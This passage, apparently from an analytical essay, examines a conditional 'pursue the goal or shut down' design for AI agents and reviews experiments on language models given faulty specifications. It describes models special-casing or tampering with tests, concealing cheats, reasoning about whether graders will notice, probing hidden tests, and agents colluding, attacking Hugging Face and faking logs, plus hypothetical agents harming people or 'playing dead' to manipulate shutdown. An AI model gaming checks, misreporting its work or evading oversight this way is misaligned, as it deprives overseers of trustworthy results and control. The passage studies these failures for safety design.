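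But a robot that can make *h* false is useless, however good its specification. Forcing a failure is worth 2 to it and running a free test is worth 1.3, so it prefers forcing the failure by a margin of 0.7. When *s* was 0.5, it preferred making *h* true by a margin of only 0.15. The valve therefore gives the robot a stronger reason to interfere, though in a safer direction.

The designers would probably notice, because the robot would switch itself off every morning. They might then lower *s* until it started making coffee, which would remove the protection just after they had learned they needed it. Conitzer has a similar worry about AI systems that seek shutdown, writing that if people respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder, the original failsafe was pointless.

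### How sure the robot has to be

The value of shutdown has a second effect, which Gillen doesn't discuss but which follows from the same payoffs. Let *p* be the probability of *h* after the robot has considered all its evidence. Pursuing *g* is worth *p*, and shutting down is worth (1 − *p*)*s*. The robot therefore pursues *g* only if

*p* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

The threshold is 0.5 when *s* is 1, about 0.67 when *s* is 2, and 0.9 when *s* is 9. A designer who raises *s* to guard against rigging also raises the threshold that the specification has to meet.

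This matters only if the test leaves some doubt, as it does when *h* means that *g* matches what the designers want. Take the illustrative rates used earlier, with even odds that *g* is correct and pass rates of 95% for a correct *g* and 20% for a faulty one. If the results of repeated tests are independent and the robot shuts down at the first failure, the requirements are:

| *s* | Probability of *h* needed | Passes needed | Correct specifications that end in shutdown |
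|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 3 | 14% |

Needless shutdowns increase slowly here because each pass is fairly strong evidence, but they increase much faster if the two lists share blind spots. In the earlier example where *q* always missed half of all faulty specifications, the probability of *h* stayed below two-thirds, so a robot that knew this and had an *s* of 2 or more would never make coffee.

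The right standard of proof depends on how much harm a faulty robot does. The user in the earlier example lost ten times as much from a faulty robot as she gained from her coffee, so she wanted to be 91% sure before it continued. Setting *s* to 10 gives the robot the same standard. But shutdown would then be worth ten times as much as success, so a robot that could influence *h* would have a strong incentive to make *h* false.

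Designers could avoid this by changing a different payoff. Nothing in Gillen's wrapper goal requires pursuing a faulty *g* to be worth exactly 0. They could make it worth −8.9 and set *s* at 1.1. The robot would then pursue *g* only if *p* is more than ten times (1 − *p*), which is again 91%. The last column below shows how much a robot that is 70% sure of *h* gains by forcing it false, compared with running a free, accurate test:

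| Shutting down when *g* is faulty | Pursuing a faulty *g* | Probability of *h* needed | Gain from forcing *h* false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 67% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 91% | 6.3 |
| 1.1 | −8.9 | 91% | 0.07 |

The third design looks best, since the robot is cautious about acting but has little reason to sabotage itself. The design's weakness is its narrow margin. If the robot can't easily force *h* false, it will prefer to make *h* true as soon as an accurate test lowers its utility by more than 0.03.

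### An agent with no other goal

As *s* rises, coffee matters less to the robot. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take this to its limit in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, where they propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make it useful by putting obstacles in its way and removing them once it has done some work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break its codes, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks.

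Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing for a machine, but designers could define shutdown as a fall in the AI's use of computing power below some threshold. During training, they could reward the AI whenever it pressed a shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the AI might learn to value pressing the button and disconnect it, so that it could keep pressing without shutting down.

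They also expect an agent that aims to shut down to take fewer excessive precautions to make sure it has met its goal. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips may keep counting them and making spares in case it has miscounted. An agent that has shut down can't take further precautions. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, it is also hard for the agent to be wrong about having shut down, because an agent that is still thinking can tell that it exists.

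Perhaps the largest benefit, in their view, is that the goal acts as a tripwire. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so people find out about the new ability without having to watch for it. Conitzer develops this into a design in which the AI's main goal is to shut down, and it helps people only if it can't. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. Any ability that would worry people should provide a way out of the inner sandbox. If people fear that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the web, for instance, they can set up a public page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it.

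Conitzer sketches a proof that this arrangement would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, but the proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the inner sandbox accounts for every dangerous ability, and that developers test an AI strong enough to escape it before they build a dangerous one. It also assumes that the AI they test presses the button at once, and that people then stop building stronger ones.

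This kind of tripwire detects dangerous abilities, not faulty instructions. Suppose someone promises to switch off a shutdown-seeking robot once hot coffee is on the desk. If the robot can't open the safe to shut itself down, it has the same reasons to take the neighbour's cup as any other robot told to fetch coffee. Gillen's check is meant to catch that plan, even when the robot is quite weak.

### Doing harm to be switched off

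The main objection to shutdown-seeking AI comes from Soares and colleagues, who worried that an agent might harm people to get itself switched off. Most agents have a reason not to threaten people, who may respond by switching them off. A shutdown-seeking agent has the opposite incentive, because being switched off is its goal. It may also go beyond threats, since serious harm is likely to bring a faster response than mild harm.

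Goldstein and Robinson treat an AI's misbehaving to get itself shut down as a problem with its surroundings that designers can correct. For example, if an AI meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will switch it off, they can do so and then make sure the next version gains less by misbehaving. They could use a "slow shutdown", cutting the AI's computing power until it is barely running and can't speed up the process. The AI may then judge that doing its work is a better way to get shut down. Goldstein and Robinson think the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that no surroundings could prevent such manipulation. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only during development, to test the process developers will later use to build AIs with other goals, though the released AIs would then have no tripwire.

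This is a reasonable answer for disturbing pictures. It is less convincing if the first offence is serious, because the designers can learn from it only after somebody has been hurt. A slow shutdown also works only if people stick to it. Somebody whose kitchen is on fire will switch the AI off immediately, and a capable AI can predict this.

An agent with Gillen's goal has less reason to frighten people, because *h* depends on what a planner would do. If the robot can edit *q*, it can make the check fail without anyone noticing. If it can't, it may try to change the outside world instead. On a public holiday, for example, it could phone the café owners and persuade them to open, so that the planner for *g* orders from all twelve and fails the check. If the designers can add statements to *q* while the robot is running, the robot could also alarm them into adding one that no plan satisfies.

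The escape valve also conflicts with a standard requirement for safe shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the shutdown button as a simple case of the broader problem of making an AI's goal depend on some fact without giving the AI a reason to manipulate that fact. The escape valve weakens the AI's incentive to prevent shutdown but gives it an incentive to cause shutdown.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a much stricter design. An assistant can disable its off-switch and act on its own, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Its highest-priority utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other two. An assistant that finds a fault in its goal and shuts down without asking therefore scores as badly on this utility as one that disables the switch and carries on. This rule suits an assistant with somebody nearby to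 ask, but Gillen's agent is supposed to stop even when nobody is there, so it seems to need some willingness to shut itself down.

### What has to stop

Gillen defines the shutdown branch only as the goal of shutting down immediately. Soares and colleagues also assumed they had a suitable shutdown goal, but called the assumption unrealistic because defining safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem. With the escape valve in place, shutdown may be the outcome the robot values most, so a mistake in defining shutdown could do more harm than a mistake in *g*.

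The robot might achieve its goal in a bad way. Conitzer points out that an AI told to shut itself down could do so by blowing up the world, while one told to press a button might find a way to press it and keep running. He suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button.

How long the agent has to stay off also matters. Goldstein and Robinson worry that an agent that wants a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. They expect fewer such precautions from one that wants to stay off for good. This seems too optimistic, because such an agent has a reason to prevent anyone from ever restarting it. The word "immediately" in Gillen's version probably helps more. An agent that cares only about being off within the next minute has no reason to prepare for next year, and little time to do it.

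Shutdown should also cover anything else working for the robot. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a variable *S* to record whether the AI system and any subagents have shut down, and a separate variable to record whether the agent decides to obey a shutdown request. The two can differ if the agent decides to stop but has already created subagents that won't. Suppose the coffee robot has set up a small program that keeps ordering from cafés until a cup arrives. If the robot switches itself off while that program is still running, *S* does not record a shutdown.

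Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to build subagents that also seek shutdown, because it could choose their goals badly, just as its designers could have chosen its goal badly. But it needs the subagents to be safe only until it shuts down. What they do to people afterwards doesn't affect its goal, unless they might switch it back on.

Including copies in the definition can also cause problems. One reader of Gillen's post joked that an agent might count its copies as part of itself and keep making more of them to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson mention a worse case, in which an AI believes it is identical to all similar AIs and tries to destroy the world to make sure they are all off. Conitzer adds that even an AI that cares only about itself might help others like it to shut down. If it reasons evidentially, it will treat its helpfulness as evidence that the others will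 help it in return. He thinks it might be enough to tell the AI to shut itself down without help from other AIs.

An agent can also appear to have stopped when it hasn't. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can enter but never leave. Designers can add further conditions for a state to count as safe, such as the agent having created no remote subagents, though this may be hard to measure. An agent "plays dead" when it enters a state that closely resembles a safe one but has a way out. For the coffee robot, this could be a standby mode with a timer. The paper shows that an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and that an agent that used to shut down may then never do so.

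### A plan abandoned halfway

If the robot runs its check before acting, it can usually stop without consequences. But Gillen hopes to extend the scheme to an agent that notices a fault only after it has started acting, when an immediate shutdown could, for example, leave a pan on a lit stove.

Carey and Everitt define two ways in which an agent can shut down appropriately. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

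- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever a person asks it to.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the person asks whenever shutting down would be better for her than letting it continue.
- **Caution:** shutting it down never leaves her worse off on average than some neutral level, which they set at 0.

Without the third condition, an agent could obey every order it received and still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that nobody would want to shut it down.

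These conditions require constant supervision, so Carey and Everitt also define *shutdown alignment*, which fits Gillen's agent better because it doesn't depend on a request. Let *x* be the information a person would have when deciding whether to ask for shutdown, and let *U* be how well things go for her. An agent is shutdown aligned if, for every *x* that can arise,

E[*U* | *x*] < E[*U* if the agent shuts down | *x*]

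implies that the agent certainly shuts down. They prove that an agent that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is worth at least 0 to the person on average. In each situation, the agent either shuts down or does at least as well as if it had. Its average result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which caution puts at 0 or more.

An agent can be shutdown aligned without the person being in control. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, but it still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what she really wants. If she simply wanted it to obey her, she would be better off without it.

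The comparison in their definition differs from the one that Gillen's agent makes. His agent stops if its specification is faulty, while theirs stops if stopping is better for the person from that moment on. At the start of a task, the two usually agree. Halfway through, they may not. Suppose the robot has placed orders with twelve cafés when it discovers that its plan breaks the held-back statement about money. The results for the user might be:

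| When the robot finds the fault | It stops dead | It cancels the orders, then stops | It carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it orders | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| After it orders | −6 | −1 | −4 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Once the drivers are on their way, a robot that stops immediately leaves the user to deal alone with twelve deliveries she knows nothing about. A shutdown-aligned robot would not have to stop then, because carrying on is better for her. Gillen's robot would still stop, because *g* is faulty and its goal is to shut down immediately.

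Designers could try to make every moment a safe one to stop. Carey and Everitt study a single request to shut down, but they note that one can treat each step of a longer task as a separate shutdown problem, so that caution applies throughout. A robot designed this way would boil water in a kettle that switches itself off, and would not leave a pan on a gas flame. Carey and Everitt suggest using existing methods that favour small or reversible effects to approximate caution without a complete description of what the person values.

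Gillen's agent has some reason of its own to preserve a safe way to shut down. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that it will later find a fault, and *s* is 2. If it would otherwise be unable to shut down in that case, a reliable way to do so is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to it. Utility indifference gives an agent less reason to preserve this ability. Carey and Everitt explain that such an agent doesn't prepare for a shutdown request and may create subagents that won't obey one. They describe a variant, causal indifference, that makes the agent prepare for a request without trying to influence whether one comes.

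But Gillen's agent values the shutdown branch only while it is unsure of its specification. If the first pass makes the agent certain of *h*, it expects never to need the branch and has no reason to use resources to keep it available. The extension Gillen hopes for therefore needs an agent that stays somewhat unsure of its specification throughout the task.

That doubt also makes a high value for shutdown more troublesome. Suppose the robot starts out 96% sure that its specification is sound and can learn about *h* as it works. With *s* at 2, it stops when it sees something at least 12 times as likely under a faulty specification as under a sound one. With *s* at 9, a ratio of about 2.7 is enough. The robot with the higher *s* will therefore stop halfway through more often, when stopping is most likely to cause damage.

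A shutdown could do much more damage if people have come to rely on the system. Conitzer imagines an AI that takes a long time to find a way to shut itself down, and by then people depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Going back to an older version may not help, because if a change in the world made the shutdown possible, the older version might shut down too. Gillen's agent could cause the same problem if it discovered after years of service that its specification had always been faulty.

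Carey and Everitt write that simply switching off a system could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work on to other agents. They say a system that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". For the coffee robot, this would mean cancelling the orders, turning off the stove and telling the user what had happened.

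But those instructions are a goal specification too, and an optimiser can satisfy them in ways nobody wanted. The quickest way to cancel twelve orders might be to tell every café that the house is on fire. The check would not catch this, because it tests only the optimiser's plan for *g*.

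## How language models respond to a faulty specification

Nobody appears to have built an agent with Gillen's conditional goal. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a language model a faulty specification, sometimes with an order to stop if it finds a fault, and observe what it does. These experiments test how trained models respond to instructions, but they don't show what goals the models have, or whether any goal has the form "*g* if *h*, else shutdown". A model may stop at a fault because it was told to, and continue past a similar fault without that instruction.

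### Tests that contradict the task

Most of these experiments use a method from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It starts with programming tasks that have a written specification and automatic tests, and alters the tests so that no correct program can pass. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the function to reject 7. A model can pass that test only by breaking the specification, so every pass counts as cheating.

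ImpossibleBench includes two altered versions of each of 103 short problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so a program would have to give two different results for the same input to pass both.

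The tests resemble a faulty *g*, and the written specification describes what the designers want. But the model can read both, so the fault is much easier to find than the one in the coffee robot's instructions.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three of the newest models from the AI company Anthropic on the short problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. All three cheated by writing a special case into the program, and none passed a conflicting task.

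For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 simpler tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but they also said that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. Each model attempted every task six times, with different amounts of pressure and with or without a notice that a human auditor would review its changes.

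| Model | Attempts with cheating (of 120) | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here, although it cheated on 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks. The greater difficulty of Ghosh's problems doesn't obviously explain the difference, because Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on repairs that were easy in their original form. The two experiments also used different prompts and tools. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model with particular tasks and instructions, and designers couldn't rely on a rate measured in one setting when using the model in another.

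Asking the models what they would do also didn't reveal whether they would cheat. Ozer and Nti had earlier given each model 200 hypothetical dilemmas, and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the dishonest shortcut, but it then cheated in 86% of the coding attempts. This supports Gillen's choice to run the planner to see what it would do with *g*, rather than rely on the agent's own account.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

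Two AI judges read the reasoning behind all 467 cheating attempts in Ozer and Nti's experiment. In 97% of the attempts, both judges found that the model had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. In about a third of the attempts, the model had called its own approach a hack or cheating. The models that recognised the conflict pursued the faulty goal even though they had the information that *h* is meant to provide.

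Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. They told the model to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and assured it that this was acceptable. All seven models made a total of 280 attempts under this instruction, and none cheated. In 279 attempts, the model left the test failing and reported it. Under matching conditions without the instruction, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time.

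Ozer and Nti conclude that the original instructions included a goal and a rule without specifying which took priority, and that most models chose the goal. This seems right, and it makes "cheating" a slightly harsh word for what the models did. It also suggests that the models, which could detect the fault, had no agreed response to it. However, the comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, and the fault was a very obvious one, a single wrong test among five.

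Ghosh got a similar result by adding one sentence that told Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests. The model cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks without the sentence and on 1 with it. Its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed, at 28 of 30 compared with 29 of 30, though a sample this small would reveal only a large drop.

Older models responded less uniformly. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting version of the short problems. All four asked for a function that met the specification and forbade changes to the tests, but they differed in what else they contained:

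| Prompt | Further instructions |
|---|---|
| A | Pass all the tests |
| B | None |
| C | Examine the tests critically and explain any errors; a correct program matters more than passing |
| D | Examine the tests critically; if any is flawed, stop, explain the error, and don't write code around it |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks with prompts A and B. GPT-5 cheated on 1% with prompt D, and o3 on 33%. The choice of prompt didn't significantly affect results on the original tasks, which were possible to complete, so the order to stop didn't seem to make the models quit many tasks needlessly.

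Prompt D combines an order to stop with a request for criticism and a ban on the usual way of cheating, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the order to stop. The improvement was also much smaller on real software. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting repairs under the strict prompt, which included the order to stop, and on 66% under a looser one. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and 55%, respectively.

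Anthropic's tests also show that such instructions are unreliable. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's published results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special instruction and on 20% with an instruction against it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction reduced cheating by Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%. Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%), though the increase could be due to chance.

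An agent with the goal *u* would stop whenever it believed *h* was false. If a designer wrote "else shutdown" into the prompt of one of these models, the model would stop less reliably than that agent, and the designer would have to measure how much less reliably for each kind of task.

A model may also detect a fault without reporting it. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned their special cases while working. When Ghosh asked for a final report to the user, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 instances of cheating, including three by Haiku. Requesting a report takes little effort, so designers could do it after every task, alongside any other measures to make the agent stop. But Ghosh's request invited candour, and a report written without that invitation might disclose less.

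### A way to stop

In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues made each model continue for a fixed number of turns and gave it feedback on the tests it had failed. They told it to stop if it found a flawed test, but it had no way to end the task. They then ran a version in which the model could end the task immediately by flagging it for human intervention.

This exit reduced cheating on the conflicting repairs from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly.

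An order to stop therefore seems to work much better when the model has a way to stop. Without the exit, a model that refused to cheat kept receiving the same list of failed tests. Such feedback can itself increase cheating. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised cheating on the conflicting repairs from 33% to 38%. Ozer and Nti likewise found that three models cheated in 86% of attempts after being told that they had failed repeatedly, compared with 68% without pressure. A threat of shutdown made almost no difference, at 67%. These comparisons by type of pressure were exploratory, and the registered test, which pooled both types, was not significant after correction.

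In Gillen's design, the optimiser must therefore be able to choose the shutdown branch easily at every point where it might discover a fault. The Opus 4.1 result shows that making an exit available isn't enough. The exit in the experiment also summoned a person, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being able to stop from the effect of being able to hand the problem over, and Gillen's agent would often only be able to stop.

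In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three recent models seven repair tasks with contradictory tests, told them about the contradiction, and let them choose among actions that included stopping, refusing and escalating to a human. When the instructions forbade changing the tests but didn't specify what to do about a contradiction, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all six usable runs. When the instructions were adapted from ImpossibleBench and required the model to stop at a flawed test, it escalated in none of seven runs and tended to stop instead. It never edited a test under either set of instructions.

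The order to stop thus seems to have produced silence instead of a useful report. There were very few runs, but it is plausible that such an order can prevent a useful report, and this matters for an agent whose only goal is to shut down immediately. A robot that shuts down without explanation gives little help to the investigation Byrnes wanted after every shutdown.

Zhang also tested what happens when a message falsely claims that a human has authorised changes to the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the tests in two of seven runs when it had a full set of editing tools, and in none of seven when editing was more laborious. The count covers only changes to the test files, so it could miss other kinds of cheating.

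The forged permission shows that when a stop condition exists only as an instruction, another instruction can appear to cancel it. Under Gillen's rule, only the test may change the agent's belief about *h*, so his agent would ignore a forged note that its specification was fine.

Designers could look for contradictions before any model starts work. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that translates a task's description and tests into formal statements, then uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to certify that no program could satisfy both. This takes the decision away from the agent, so the agent's temptations no longer affect it. But the certificate is reliable only if the translation is accurate, and the tool can find only contradictions. The instruction "Hot coffee on the desk in five minutes" contains no contradiction, and its fault appears only when somebody compares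 a plan for carrying it out with wishes that the instruction leaves out.

### Tests that the model never sees

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental match to Gillen's split between *g* and *q*. It tests AI coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that the agent can run as often as it likes, and held-out tests that it never sees.

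The visible tests examine one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group results, and a held-out test would require both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements and are redundant in the sense that Byrnes approved of. For every task, Zhao and colleagues also had a reference program that passed both sets of tests.

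They measured the gap

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three strategies for searching through candidate programs. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines. For those with over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. In one case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

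More searching didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on. Goodhart's law would predict this for an optimiser given more time to work on the same imperfect proxy. Task length only roughly predicted the size of the gap, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the measure Zhao and colleagues used.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. A program whose features work separately but fail together may just contain ordinary bugs. More capable models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if part of the gap reflects a lack of skill.

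For Gillen's purposes, the agent would be right to stop even when its plan fails *q* through incompetence, because nobody should carry out such a plan. But the designers could then wrongly blame the specification and rewrite it when they needed a better planner. And since a plan has to satisfy all of *q*, an agent with his check would probably shut down on most of the larger tasks.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the faulty tests entirely from the model in their impossible repair tasks, cheating fell nearly to zero. In most of the few remaining passes, the model seemed to have written code general enough to handle unexpected tests. This is encouraging for the non-rigged test, because it suggests that a planner without information about a check rarely passes by exploiting it.

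Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the original tasks, presumably because a programmer can learn from tests what the user wants. Gillen's design has the same drawback, because the optimiser can't use any statement that the designers move from *g* to *q*. If "no loud noises" is only in *q*, the planner may choose a noisy coffee grinder when a quiet one is beside it, and the robot then shuts down over a fault it could easily have avoided.

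Making the tests visible but read-only preserved the models' performance and prevented them from benefiting from edits, but it did not stop them from writing special cases for the tests. The equivalent for the coffee robot would be freezing *q* but letting the inner planner read it. The planner couldn't delete the statement about money, but it could still bill a stranger.

### Models that think about the check

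The non-rigged test works only if the planner isn't trying to pass it. Joe Needham and colleagues, whom Ghosh cites, reported in 2025 that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. In Ghosh's experiment, models remarked that the task looked like a test in only 1 of 570 transcripts from runs without a monitoring notice. That is weak evidence that the models didn't notice, because their reasoning was hidden and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no other text.

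Ozer and Nti could read the models' reasoning, but only in summary for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini. In 35% of the cheating attempts, the model considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. The share ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 72% for Kimi K3. Even a slight suspicion of being checked can give a planner a reason to disguise its plan, and a model that considers what a reviewer might notice presumably has at least a slight suspicion.

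Telling models about a check sometimes reduces cheating. With the notice about a human auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fell from 97% to 75% of attempts, and Kimi K3's fell from 57 of 60 to 26 of 60. DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often as without it, but the share of their cheating attempts in which they considered detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen.

In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times without such a notice, 8 times when told that an AI would review the transcript, and 6 times when told either that a person would review the work or only that the session was recorded. Such notices can help reduce cheating, but they also make it harder to use a check as evidence, because one sentence about the check can change what a model produces.

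Avoiding detection may not fully explain the notices' effect. The plain rule against special-casing worked better than any of the notices, though it didn't mention an observer. When Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second tool and falsely described it as unrecorded, the model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks but never used that tool to cheat. A notice may work partly by reminding the model what people want. If so, the planner's information about the check partly substitutes for a better *g*.

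More capable agents have gone further and investigated the check itself. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model tried to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed material that revealed the expected answer. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its documentation for the model.

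The cheating made METR's main measurement almost meaningless. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

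METR considers none of these figures robust. Secrecy gives *q* little protection when the planner can act where *q* is stored. Gillen's inner planner has less opportunity to find it, because it only returns a plan and can't search for *q*.

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation. METR was still somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Similarly, designers who saw no sign that a planner had tried to pass their check would still need an independent reason to think it hadn't, such as knowledge of what its world model contained.

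A month later, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that should have worked in isolation began to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

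Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, sometimes by tampering with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. It adds that 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked material, so anyone who relied on the agents' own records could have been misled.

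These agents treated the check as an obstacle, as Gillen had predicted a clever planner would, and did so on a large scale. Their behaviour fits a goal about the result of a test, so it doesn't show what an agent with *u* would do. But training usually rewards a model for its score, so a model that a developer tried to train to have *u* could end up with a goal about the score instead.
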